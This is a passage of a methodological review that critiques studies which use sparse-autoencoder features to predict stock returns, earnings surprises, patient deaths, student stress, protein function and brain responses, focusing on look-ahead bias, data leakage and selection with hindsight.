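Chen, Didisheim and colleagues conclude that interpretable features predict returns better than dense activations, and that even 50 of them are enough. The second claim is statistically weak. With six years of daily returns, the difference between the two portfolios' Sharpe ratios would have a standard error of about 0.18 even if their returns correlated at 0.9, and the gap between 3.84 and 3.67 is about the same size. The gap between 5.22 and 3.67 is much too large to be sampling error. Both ratios fall sharply when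 large firms are given more weight, so a large part of the predictability is in small firms, which are usually more expensive to trade.

### Small gains in accuracy

The full set of features raises accuracy by only 0.55 percentage points but the Sharpe ratio by 42%. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a portfolio makes 150 independent bets a day on stocks that each move up or down by 1%, and each bet is right with probability p. The average daily return is (2p − 1)%, and the standard deviation is about 1/√150 %, so

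Sharpe ratio ≈ (2p − 1) × √150 × √252.

An accuracy of 50.90% gives a Sharpe ratio of 3.5, and 51.45% gives 5.6. The Sharpe ratio depends on the margin over 50%, which grows from 0.90 to 1.45 points, an increase of 61%. Each bet is barely better than chance, but the portfolio averages over so many bets that most of the noise cancels.

In the actual study, accuracy and the Sharpe ratio are less closely connected. Accuracy covers every firm in the news, while the portfolio holds only the top and bottom fifths. Accuracy also counts correct predictions equally, whether the return moves by 0.1% or 10%. Because only 48.7% of returns were positive, always predicting "no rise" would be right about 51.3% of the time, more often than the dense benchmark and nearly as often as the full set of features. It would be useless for trading, though, because it can't rank firms. The accuracy figures are therefore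 poor evidence for either representation, and the case for the features depends on the Sharpe ratios.

### What the language model has already read

Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024, so its training text could cover most of the test period. This can cause look-ahead bias, which fitting the regression to earlier years does not prevent. For example, a February 2020 alert about a cruise line's bookings might not mention lockdowns, but a model trained on text about the rest of 2020 may still represent the cruise line as a company in trouble, and the regression can use that information.

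Chen, Didisheim and colleagues respond that any contamination affects both methods, because both apply the same model to the same alerts. At best, this argument supports the comparison between 5.22 and 3.67. It doesn't make either figure a realistic estimate of what a trader would have earned. Even the comparison is reliable only if memorised information is equally easy to extract from layer 20's features and from the final layer, which they didn't test. They also cite evidence that small models are less likely to memorise individual firms' daily returns. This makes it less likely that Gemma memorised exact returns, but it could still have learned that 2020 was a terrible year for cruise lines.

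*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates how much of a firm's outcome a model has memorised from how much it uses that memory in a forecast. A prompted forecast is biased only if the model has memorised the outcome and uses that memory. But a regression on activations could use memorised information that doesn't affect the model's answer, so tests of prompted forecasts may understate the risk of lookahead bias in studies of SAE features.

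One way to measure look-ahead bias is to train models only on text from before the events they predict. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected by that year. The models then classified 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company's stock. A portfolio based on these classifications had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each headline was classified by the previous year's model, and 3.65 when the 2024 model classified all of them. With PIT, a similar family of larger models, the ratios were 3.37 and 3.52.

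Yan and colleagues also ran a regression to isolate the effect of look-ahead. With sᶠ as the score from the model that couldn't know the future and sᵇ as the score from the 2024 model, they predicted the next day's return from

β₁sᶠ + β₂(sᵇ − sᶠ),

together with controls for the firm and the date. They found that β₂ was clearly positive, worth 0.26 percentage points of return per standard deviation, and interpreted this as a premium from look-ahead. But the expression can be rewritten as (β₁ − β₂)sᶠ + β₂sᵇ, so β₂ is just the coefficient on the 2024 model's score when both scores are in the regression. It would be positive for any second model that read some headlines better than the first, even one with no knowledge of the future. A useful control would be a second model with the same early cutoff, trained from a different seed.

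Other evidence suggests that the bias is fairly small. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) built a similar series of models, fitted regressions to their embeddings of news, and found only modest look-ahead bias in the return predictions. A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), prompted the models for answers instead and reached the same conclusion. Its model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.76 for an ordinary model, but the paper attributes part of that gap to the ordinary model's greater capacity. Look-ahead bias therefore probably doesn't explain all of the SAE features' 42% advantage, especially since the bias would have to help the features more than the dense activations. However, most of these tests used prompted answers, and most of the models were much smaller than Gemma-2-9B.

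### Choosing features with later years

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues also chose their smaller feature sets partly using returns from the test years, which is the same mistake as ranking features before splitting the data. To use the same features in every year, they ranked them once, by the average size of their coefficients over all the training windows. Returns from 2019, for example, are in the training windows for the 2020 to 2023 tests, so they helped choose the features that were then tested on 2019.

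The full set of 7,278 features involves no such ranking, so its result of 5.22 isn't affected. The bias does affect the results for 10 to 3,000 features, including the claim that 50 features beat the dense benchmark. The size of the bias is unknown, but removing it would take little extra work because the researchers already have coefficients for each window. They only need to rank the features separately in each window and refit the smaller regressions.

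Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Price Charts Rhyme*, handled selection more carefully. They predicted returns from pictures of each stock's last 20 days of prices and trading volume. A vision model finds the 1,000 most similar charts from the past, and the forecast is the average return over the five days that followed those charts. A past chart is eligible only once those five days are over. The researchers fine-tuned the vision model on charts from 1993 to 1999, chose its settings using 2000, and then froze it. They also trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its representations from 1993 to 2000 and froze that too. The tests run from 2001 to 2025. (The original vision model is more recent, but its training used general images and no stock returns, so it is an unlikely source of leakage.)

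To find the features most related to returns, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each test year. For 2010, they would fit it on data through 2007, use 2008 and 2009 to choose the penalty strength, and refit it on all data through 2009, so that no data from 2010 or later affects the feature ranking for 2010. A feature's importance for that year is its share of the total size of the coefficients.

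They then pooled the rankings from all the test years into one list of 100 features, so the list reflects the whole period. Pooling does not affect the forecasts, because the portfolio uses the average returns of similar charts and the list serves only to interpret the model. Thirty of the features were active on charts that consistently looked alike, such as charts with a quiet period interrupted by one sharp spike. The other 70 had no clear visual description, even though they ranked among the best predictors.

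The 30 features fall into 11 groups, and no single group explains much of the performance. Removing the stocks that most strongly activate the spike group lowered the portfolio's Sharpe ratio only from 6.37 to 5.90. The ratio fell further, to 2.32, when the researchers shifted every current chart's representation away from one feature for volatile prices and left the past charts unchanged. The feature's direction therefore affects which past charts the model retrieves. The same shift along features for well-known chart patterns lowered the ratio less on average, which suggests that the drop isn't just from disturbing the representation.

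The study also shows that a high Sharpe ratio can depend heavily on stocks that are hard to trade. The portfolio returned 14% a year among the easiest stocks to trade and 119% among the hardest. Trading costs reduced the overall return from 85% to 55% a year, even though the strategy traded only once a week. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues trade every day and report Sharpe ratios before trading costs.

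### Hindsight in steering

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues also steered Gemma by changing its feature values. In one exercise, they had the model classify each alert as positive or negative for the stock and traded on its answers. It classified 67.6% of alerts as positive. Turning down a feature for positive sentiment reduced this proportion gradually to 58.4%, and the portfolio's Sharpe ratio rose from 4.24 to as much as 4.51. Telling the model in the prompt to be less optimistic made it classify almost every alert as negative. In another exercise, strengthening a feature for risk aversion shifted its answers smoothly from a stock fund to government bonds, while prompts caused sudden jumps.

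These results show that the features can influence Gemma's answers. They are weaker evidence that steering improves forecasts, because the researchers compared seven steering strengths on the same data and had no rule that a trader in 2019 could have used to choose one in advance.

The role of hindsight is clearer in another example. Gemma wrongly predicted that short-term Treasury rates would rise during the 2008 financial crisis, and the researchers corrected this by strengthening a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds. They already knew how the central bank had responded to the crisis, so the correction does not show that steering would have improved a forecast at the time.

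### The dense benchmark and earnings surprises

Another weakness of the comparison with dense activations is that the SAE features come from layer 20 and the dense benchmark from the final layer. A model's final layer is specialised for predicting the next token, and a middle layer may represent the content of the alert better, so sparsity may not be the only reason the SAE features did better. The number of inputs also differs (7,278 features against 3,584 dense activations), but this probably matters less, since 3,000 features also did much better than the benchmark, although they were chosen with the help of hindsight.

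A study of company earnings gives some idea of how much the layer can matter. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, used 9,324 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present their results and take questions from analysts. The outcome is the next quarter's earnings surprise,

surprise = (reported earnings per share − mean analyst forecast) / (standard deviation of analyst forecasts).

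The study dropped earnings surprises between −0.5 and 0.5 and predicted whether the rest were positive or negative. The analysts' forecasts date from the month after the earnings call, so analysts could already have taken the call into account. This makes the test demanding, because the features have to capture information that analysts missed.

Zhang and colleagues summed each SAE feature over the whole transcript, kept the features that best separated the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression. They selected features either with an F-test, which looks at each feature alone, or with boosted decision trees, which can also detect combinations. Selection with trees worked slightly better. They trained the regression on calls from 2012 and 2013 and used calls from 2014 for validation and testing. With 1,500 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the AUC was 0.657. The same model's final-layer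 activations gave 0.628 with logistic regression and 0.634 with a small neural network. Using 4,500 features from the larger Gemma-2-9B raised the AUC to 0.668, but the paper reports results for final-layer activations only from the smaller model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried SAEs on other layers of Gemma-2-2B. The AUC was 0.632 at layer 5 and 0.635 at layer 20, almost the same as the dense results. The advantage of the SAE features therefore depends on taking them from the middle of the model, and the study reports no dense result from there. With 1,389 test calls, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.015, so differences of 0.02 to 0.03 could be partly due to chance.

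The pooling also favours the features over the dense activations, as it did in Gallifant and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues summed the features over up to 20,000 tokens but took the dense activations from only the last token, which usually belongs to the closing remarks. They also had no baseline for length or industry. One of the top features is described as "references to urban environments and their characteristics". Zhang and colleagues consider it relevant to corporate earnings, but it might simply identify property companies.

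It is also unclear how strictly the predictions were tested on calls later than those used for training. The paper's data summary places the validation calls in the first half of 2014 and the test calls in the second half, but elsewhere the paper describes a random split of the 2014 calls, five-fold cross-validation and a test set from 2011. If the folds mixed years, some predictions relied on later calls. Even with a strict split by date, memorisation would remain a problem, because Gemma 2 was released a decade after these calls and its training data may include both the transcripts and the results that followed.

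### Requirements for a clean forecast test

The test texts and the outcomes they predict should postdate the training data of both the language model and the SAE. For Gemma 2, this leaves only alerts from roughly mid-2024 onwards. Two years of daily returns would give a Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.7, so a test on one recent model that meets this condition can detect only large differences. The alternative is to train an SAE on a model with an early cutoff, such as the 2018 version of DatedGPT, and test it on the years since. The regression can still be fitted to texts from before the cutoff. If it learns to rely on outcomes the model memorized, it will perform worse in the test years, but memorization will not inflate the test score.

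Researchers should use only the data in each training window to make any choice that depends on returns, such as how to rank the features, how many to keep, what penalty to set and what steering strength to use, if any. The selected features may then differ from year to year. Researchers can pool the lists afterwards to describe what the model relied on, as Chen, Liu and colleagues did, as long as they don't trade on the pooled list.

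Finally, the dense baseline should come from the same layer as the SAE features. For the Reuters study, this would mean fitting the same yearly regression to Gemma's dense activations at layer 20. We could then attribute the improvement to the SAE if the Sharpe ratio stayed near 3.67, or to the layer if it rose to about 5.

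## Clinical, behavioural and biological records

News alerts have timestamps, so a researcher can easily tell which ones came before a trade. With hospital records, phone traffic and protein measurements, the researcher has to decide which part of each record the prediction may use (the observation window) and how to split the rows into training and test sets. Both decisions depend on the intended use. Whatever would be new in practice should not appear in both sets.

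| Intended use | The prediction may use | Test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Warn that a new patient may die | Events stored in the first 48 hours | Other patients, still in hospital at 48 hours |
| Estimate the stress of someone new | That person's phone traffic | People absent from the training data |
| Follow the stress of someone already enrolled | Traffic to date and past surveys | Later weeks from the same people |
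| Choose the next variant of a protein to make | Variants already measured | Variants with new mutations |
| Predict the function of an unfamiliar protein | Its sequence | Protein families absent from the training data |

### A model of hospital records

Sainsbury and colleagues (May 2026) used a model with 14.5 million parameters. Gemma-2-9B, used in the Reuters study, is more than 600 times as large. *FlatASCEND* (2026), a companion paper, explains that each coded event in a record, such as a creatinine result in the middle fifth of values, is one token. The model learns to predict the next event and the time until it happens. About half of all events happen at the same time as the previous one, so the model estimates the chance of no delay separately from the length of any delay.

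The SAE turns 384 activations at layer 6 into 3,072 features, 16 of which are active at each event. In the outpatient data, nearly half of the input-layer features respond to a single token, while the average layer-6 feature responds to about 30. The layer-6 feature that best predicts death in MIMIC-IV responds most to high troponin (a sign of heart damage), and also to high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. This finding may not be stable, since only 21% of layer-6 features recurred across seeds in the outpatient data.

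The researchers predicted death by fitting a logistic regression, with a penalty on squared coefficients, to each patient's average feature values. They did the same with the dense activations from layer 6, and used token counts as a further baseline. The features and dense activations therefore came from the same layer and were pooled the same way, unlike in the Reuters and earnings-call studies.

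### Full records and early windows

The table gives AUCs for predicting death. eICU contains intensive-care records from 208 hospitals, and INSPECT contains outpatient records. The INSPECT window covers one year of events, with deaths counted over three years.

| Records | Events used | SAE features | Dense activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
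| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU | Full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT | Full record | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The features have the highest AUC in every full-record comparison but a lower AUC than the dense activations in every early window. In the early windows of MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, they also do worse than token counts.

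Leakage probably helps the SAE features more than the dense activations because it comes from rare, decisive events. Suppose a stay has 500 events, one of them a comfort-care order, and some feature is active only on such orders. The feature's average over the stay is tiny for this patient but exactly zero for patients with no such order, so a regression can separate them with a large coefficient. In the dense activations, the order's effect on the averages is mixed with the effects of the other 499 events. Early in a stay, there is often no decisive event, and the risk depends more on how abnormal many results are. An SAE that keeps 16 features per event may discard some of that information.

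Sainsbury and colleagues also propose more generally that features are better for predicting discrete events such as death, and dense activations for quantities such as length of stay. On INSPECT, the dense activations explained 67% of the variance in length of stay, compared with 13% for the features. Raising K from 16 to 128 increased the features' AUC for death to 0.960 but made their predictions of length of stay worse than guessing the mean. A larger K retains more information, so overfitting is a more likely cause of that decline than information loss. All these results come from full records. The features' advantage in predicting death disappears in the early windows, and a full record already covers the whole stay whose length the regression is supposed to predict.

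A model can easily reach a very high AUC if its inputs include information recorded after the outcome. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV from billing diagnoses alone and reached an AUC of 0.976 with logistic regression. Hospitals finalise these codes after the patient has left or died, and the strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome of the current hospital stay, 37 used codes from that same stay.

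Even the 48-hour figures may partly reflect information about the outcome itself. Sainsbury and colleagues cut each sequence at 48 hours but don't mention excluding patients who died earlier, for whom the window contains the entire stay. FlatASCEND also has a token for death. They removed it from the token counts but don't say whether they removed it from the sequences that produced the features and dense activations. If it remained, the features and activations had an unfair advantage over the counts, which would make it more striking that the features predicted worse than the counts in MIMIC-IV.

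MIMIC-IV doesn't record when during a stay each diagnosis code became known, so placing the codes at admission would put later information into any window of data used for prediction. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the time of prediction first, then checking when the record system stored each variable. Even the "present on admission" flag is unsafe, because staff add it after assigning the codes.

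The position of the window matters as much as its length. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* measures how well a model detects coming deaths using data from the last 48 hours of a stay, and notes that this is easier than early warning. A clinician can't use such a window directly because nobody knows at the time that the last 48 hours have begun.

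The two early-window comparisons outside MIMIC-IV are less certain. In eICU, with 266 deaths among 5,000 stays, the AUC gap of 0.009 between dense activations and features is well within the error of either AUC. FlatASCEND had never trained on eICU, but the SAE and the regression had, so the result is evidence that the model transfers to other hospitals but little evidence about whether a fixed dictionary does. The INSPECT comparison includes 41 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.045. The dense activations' lead of 0.103 over the features is suggestive, and their lead of 0.015 over token counts is negligible.

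Averaging over events also discards their order. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an SAE whose 1,280 features each cover a few clinical variables and up to four stretches of time within a 48-hour episode. A feature could represent kidney results during the second night, for example. The study tests which events drive an existing model's predictions, so it doesn't show whether such features would predict death better than averaged ones.

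### Predicting disease a year or more ahead

A time gap between the record and the outcome gives further protection. If a doctor orders a scan because of suspected liver cancer, the diagnosis may follow within weeks, and a feature of the scan would "predict" something the doctor already suspected. For this reason, the outcomes in *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) were diseases that first appeared in the records one to four years after an abdominal CT scan.

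The researchers trained separate SAEs on embeddings of scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients, and tested 4,285 features against 141 diseases. After a Bonferroni correction for all 604,185 pairs, 4,463 associations remained, involving 397 features. They then applied the same SAEs to other patients without retraining. In an internal test group of 3,667 patients, 69% of the associations reproduced, and 74% reproduced among 17,224 patients at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of the scan and report associations reproduced.

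The researchers also tested directly whether the features improve prediction beyond published markers. For 21 diseases, an AI agent searched the medical literature for markers, and the researchers could measure 411 of them in their data. A regression on these markers had an average AUC of 0.749 in held-out patients, and adding ten features per disease raised it to 0.774. The comparison is fair because the researchers chose the features and fitted the regressions at the first site only. It does not show whether the features predict better than the original embeddings or independently of other illnesses. Only 27% of the 4,463 associations remained after adjustment for age, smoking, other features and similar variables.

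### The warfarin test

A feature that predicts death may not influence how FlatASCEND continues a record. Sainsbury and colleagues tested for such influence using warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and so raises a laboratory measure called the INR. In the companion work, adding warfarin to a record raised the INR results that the model then generated, with an effect of 0.052.

The researchers selected features that respond to high INR results and set them to zero or, in one condition, scaled them down. They then generated 200 continuations with warfarin and 200 without it for each of 200 patients. If the features carry the drug's effect, altering them should shrink that effect, giving a negative change. For comparison, the researchers also altered 10 to 20 random feature sets of the same size.

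| Condition | Change with INR features | Range with random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, SAE reconstruction | +0.034 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, difference only | −0.010 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, difference only | −0.039 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, features scaled down | −0.140 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

The first condition replaces the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which adds noise. The other conditions keep the original activations and add only V(z′ − z), where z′ is the altered list of features. This reduces the noise about 86-fold.

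No result fell outside the random range, so none was significant. The paper emphasises that in three conditions the change was 1.8 to 3.1 times the random average, but one of those changes, +0.034, was in the wrong direction. In the last condition, random feature sets lowered the effect by 0.055 on average, roughly enough to erase it, so the intervention seems to disrupt the association whichever features it targets.

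The test also had little chance of reaching significance. The permutation formula given earlier puts the smallest possible p-value at 1/21 (0.048) with 20 random sets and 1/11 (0.09) with 10. The result therefore doesn't show whether FlatASCEND uses these features to represent warfarin's effect.

### Repeated measurements of the same people

Hospital databases often contain several stays by the same patient. Ramadan and colleagues used 422,534 admissions from 180,640 people, and removed anyone from the test set who also had a stay in the training set. Yeo and colleagues also split their records by patient.

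The danger is greater when a study follows a few people closely. Suppose stable differences between students account for 70% of the variance in weekly stress scores, and each student contributes four training weeks and two test weeks. If the features only identified the student, perhaps through an unusual combination of apps, a flexible regression could still predict that student's average training score. These predictions would explain about 62% of the variance in the test weeks, because the same students appear in the training data, but none of the variance among new students.

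Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Packets to Patterns*, with 25 university students and 124 weekly surveys. The students' phones sent their traffic through a server that recorded its timing, volume and destination but not its content. A transformer learned to fill in missing hours from the surrounding two days, and an SAE converted its 64 activations per hour into 512 features. The outcomes were weekly scores for sleep disturbance, stress and loneliness.

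Of the 512 features, 337 were ever active. The researchers kept a feature only if the 50 windows in which it was strongest came from at least 40% of the students. Seventy passed, so nearly four-fifths of the active features were concentrated in a few students. The filter removes the most obvious markers of identity, but a feature shared by ten students can still distinguish them from the other fifteen.

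The regression separates differences between students from changes within one student:

yᵢₜ = β₀ + β_B(x̄ᵢ − x̄)/σ + β_W(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)/σ.

Here yᵢₜ is student i's score in week t, xᵢₜ is the feature's average in the week before the survey, x̄ᵢ is that student's average over all weeks, x̄ is the overall average and σ is the feature's standard deviation. A feature that merely identified a student could produce a large β_B, because it would be correlated with the student's stable traits, but it could not account for β_W, which depends only on differences between the same student's weeks.

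After false discovery rate correction, 18 feature-outcome pairs were significant, and 14 of these passed a further robustness check. Seven of the 14 reflected only differences between students, mostly in stress. The strongest feature, for midday messaging and social media, was associated with worse sleep both between students (1.94 points per standard deviation, on a scale from 4 to 20) and within students (0.64 points). It was active in only 0.4% of hours, or about 40 minutes a week. Loneliness varied mainly within students. It was higher in weeks with more phone inactivity between 2 and 4 am, which could mean that the student was asleep or lying awake.

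Simpler summaries of the same traffic, such as the share used for streaming, gave five significant differences between students and none within individual students. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that the learned features capture changes that the summaries miss, but a significant result for one set of predictors and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the two sets differ. The researchers tested each feature in a separate regression, so they didn't measure what it adds to the summaries.

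The robustness check is also weaker than it sounds. It requires a feature to reduce the prediction error by more than 0.5%, measured on the data used for fitting. All 18 pairs met this requirement, but two coefficients with no predictive value, fitted to 124 independent rows, would reduce the error by about 0.8% on average. The other condition, as stated in the paper's appendix, requires only that more than 60% of the predictions fall on the same side of the average, whether or not they are correct.

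The researchers refitted the regressions with each student left out in turn, and report that no single student accounts for the associations. This tests whether the coefficients are stable, but it doesn't predict the left-out student's scores. They could use the same 25 folds for prediction, as they did when checking that the transformer's activations encode known habits. There, the correlation between predicted and actual morning activity in left-out students was 0.75. The results so far are associations in a small group, and the researchers describe the study as a source of hypotheses.

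### Related proteins

Members of a protein family descend from a common ancestor and tend to share sequence and function. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found that SAE features in a protein language model range in scope from single amino acids to whole families. One feature identifies a barrel-shaped region in a particular group of bacterial receptors, with an F1 of 0.998. If those receptors all had some property, such as stability at high temperatures, the feature would predict it very well under a random split, which puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. That score would not measure how well the feature predicts the property in other families.

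*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, August 2025) addresses the narrower problem of predicting measurements for variants of one protein when only a few variants have been measured. The researchers used six sets of measurements on five proteins, including the fluorescence of a green jellyfish protein, and trained on 8, 24, 96 or 384 labelled variants. For each set, they adapted the protein language model ESM2 to natural relatives of the protein and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on layer 24. Neither step used the measurements.

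They averaged the features along the sequence and fitted a linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. As baselines, they fitted the same regression to layer 24's dense activations and to ESM2's output scores for each amino acid. The table averages the published rank correlations over the six sets, with 384 training variants.

| Test variants | SAE features | Dense activations | Output scores |
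|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| More mutations than in training | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Mutations not seen in training | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Mutations at new positions | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Better than the natural protein, after training on worse ones | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

In a random split, many test variants share mutations with training variants. If one mutation stops the protein from glowing, the regression can learn this from a few examples and apply it to every other variant with that mutation. It can't do this when the test mutations, or the positions where they occur, are absent from the training data. For the green protein, the features' correlation falls from 0.67 in the random split to 0.36 with new mutations and 0.26 at new positions.

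The SAE features had the highest correlation, or tied for it, in 67% of the random-split comparisons and 58% of all comparisons. Three equally good methods would each come first about a third of the time, so the features have some advantage, but it is usually small. With 24 training variants and a random split, their average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.39 for the dense activations. The largest gap in the table is at new positions, and about half of it comes from one protein whose results varied widely between runs.

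The last row matters most to an engineer who wants to improve a protein, and every method does poorly on it. (The published figures are absolute values, so some of these weak correlations may have been negative.) Tsui and colleagues still used the features to design new variants, by strengthening or weakening the most predictive ones inside ESM2 and keeping the 50 sequences with the highest predicted scores. This produced the best variant in five of the six cases and tied for the best in the sixth. However, in all but one of the six cases, the scores came from a neural network trained on the measurements.

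The exception is a set of measurements that covers every combination of amino acids at four positions, so the researchers could look up the true score of each design. The best design from the features scored 3.89, the best from the dense activations 1.69, and the best of 50 random variants 3.61. The designs from the features averaged 0.67, against 0.33 for the random variants, so the features helped. The comparison with dense activations is harder to interpret because those designs came from a different search method, whose best and average scores were both lower than those from random mutation.

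## Studies of human brain responses and reading times

Some researchers use SAE features to predict people's brain responses to language or how long they spend reading each word. Brain studies usually rely on an encoding model, a regression that uses a sentence's features to predict how strongly a small patch of brain will respond. Researchers measure these responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

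If f(s) is the list of feature values for sentence s, the predicted response of voxel v is

ŷᵥ(s) = wᵥ · f(s) + bᵥ.

Each voxel has its own weights wᵥ and constant bᵥ. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to held-out sentences. Since a voxel's response varies a little each time a person hears the same sentence, researchers often divide this correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach. With a ceiling of 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.8.

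Dense activations predict brain responses well, but superposition makes the weights fitted to them hard to interpret. *Disentangling Superpositions* explains that different combinations of meanings can give identical predictions, so the weights can't show which meaning a voxel responds to. This is one reason to use SAE features instead.

### Eight listeners and 200 sentences

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) uses brain recordings from eight people who heard 200 varied sentences three times each in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and averaged each layer-12 feature's activation over the tokens in each sentence. They tried a standard dictionary of about 16,400 features and a "Matryoshka" dictionary of about 32,000, whose first 128 features give a rough reconstruction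 on their own and whose later sets add finer detail.

They also added surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ Pr(word | preceding words).

A word has a surprisal of 3 bits if the model gives it a probability of 1/8, and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, and language areas of the brain respond more strongly to them.

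For each voxel, a filter kept the 8,000 features with the strongest individual associations, a lasso chose a few of those, and a ridge regression (which penalizes squared coefficients) set the final weights. The ridge regression always included surprisal, whatever the lasso chose. The researchers repeated all three steps within each of five folds.

The Matryoshka features predicted responses about as well as the dense activations did, using an average of 18 features per voxel. The standard dictionary did somewhat worse. As a control, the researchers also tried to predict each response from the features of the wrong sentence. Those features have realistic values but no real connection to the response, so a good score would have to come from the procedure itself. Every set of features beat this control, but that doesn't rule out confounds such as sentence length or vocabulary, because mismatching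 the sentences breaks their link to the responses too.

### Voxels that need only surprisal

Lepori and colleagues included surprisal in every regression, so they could measure what the features added to it. The features did not significantly improve predictions in voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, but they clearly did in voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meanings. The first result partly follows from how the researchers selected the difficulty voxels, since they used a response pattern that earlier work had linked to surprisal. They present this result as a check that the method recovers known results.

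Comparing language regions is more informative because the regions were located using a separate task that contrasted sentences with nonwords. The features improved predictions in the temporal regions, but not significantly in the middle frontal gyrus. With eight participants, this doesn't rule out a gain there. But in two 3T datasets, one with five people reading 1,000 sentences and the other with people listening to nine stories, the middle frontal gyrus also had the smallest gain, and the anterior temporal region had the largest.

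The most consistent feature, which responds to descriptions of places and scenes, had a negative weight in 156 of the 160 voxels for abstract meaning. The voxels aren't independent evidence, since everyone heard the same sentences and the researchers had picked voxels that respond alike. A better test is to select features separately on each half of the sentences. Eleven of the 15 most frequently selected features were the same in both halves. But for a single abstract-meaning voxel, only 24% of the features selected in either half appeared in both, so the lists of selected features describe groups of voxels better than individual ones.

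Lepori and colleagues labeled the features by hand, using the texts that most activate each one, so a label such as "scenery" still needs testing against separate ratings of the sentences.

The features also led to a new hypothesis. The researchers found 32 voxels that fitted neither of the known patterns but were predicted by a common set of features, including features for emotions, pronouns and people's actions. They fixed ten of these features and their signs, then searched 1,490 more voxels without using anatomy. In five participants, 143 of the 178 voxels with mostly matching signs (80%) lay in a region associated with reasoning about other people's minds. Of the 86 voxels where the features predicted the response but the signs didn't match, 20 (23%) lay in that region. The other three participants showed little evidence of the pattern. Neighbouring voxels share much of their signal,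 so the effective sample is smaller than 178. Location is still a useful independent check because it played no part in choosing the features.

### A confound created by averaging

Two of the features that Lepori and colleagues' regressions often selected, numbers 44 and 71, are active only on the first token of a sentence. Suppose such a feature has the value 12 there and zero everywhere else. Its average over a sentence of T tokens is

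(12 + 0 + … + 0) / T = 12/T,

which is 2.0 for six tokens and 0.5 for 24. The feature did the same thing in both sentences, but its column in the table differs fourfold. The column measures length, whatever the feature's description says.

All 200 sentences have the same number of words, so their token counts depend on how many words the tokenizer splits into pieces. It splits rare words more often, so features 44 and 71 indirectly measure rare vocabulary. Feature 44 was one of the two features selected most often in the language regions.

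Lepori and colleagues noticed this, and suggest that the two features capture difficulty that average surprisal misses. One possible reason is that their surprisal predictor is also an average over tokens. If a rare word splits into three tokens with surprisals of 9, 1 and 1 bits, its total surprisal is 11 bits, but its average is only 3.7. The token count could recover some of the information lost by averaging. Adding word frequency and token count to the regression would show whether the two features improve its predictions any further.

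The sum and the maximum avoid this problem, since both are 12 in either sentence, though for other features they can vary with length. A researcher can check any pooled feature by correlating it with the token count and looking at where in the text it is active.

Timing can cause a similar confound in brain data. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that contains no language and treats moments close together in the same passage as similar. In three datasets, it predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better when the training and test data included parts of the same passages, sentences or stories. When the researchers held out whole passages, its score fell to zero by design, and GPT-2 XL's score also fell. This confound is unlikely to explain Lepori and colleagues' main results, because their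 participants heard separate sentences in a scrambled order. For the story data, Lepori and colleagues held out whole stories.

### How to read a nested comparison

Reading times make the need for controls especially clear. Long and rare words take longer to read, so a feature for medical vocabulary would predict slow reading even if readers had no particular difficulty with medicine. A nested comparison measures what the features add once the regression includes such variables. The baseline model might be

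log(time) = β₀ + β₁(length) + β₂(frequency) + β₃(position) + β₄(surprisal) + reader + word + error,

where the reader and word terms allow for people who read slowly in general and words that are slow for everyone. Regressions with terms of this kind are called mixed models. The full model adds k columns of features:

log(time) = baseline + γ₁c₁ + γ₂c₂ + … + γₖcₖ.

The baseline is nested in the full model because setting every γ to zero gives it back. Each model has a likelihood, the probability (strictly, a probability density) that it assigns to the observed reading times, and the usual measure of improvement is the gain in log-likelihood,

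ΔlogL = logL(full) − logL(baseline).

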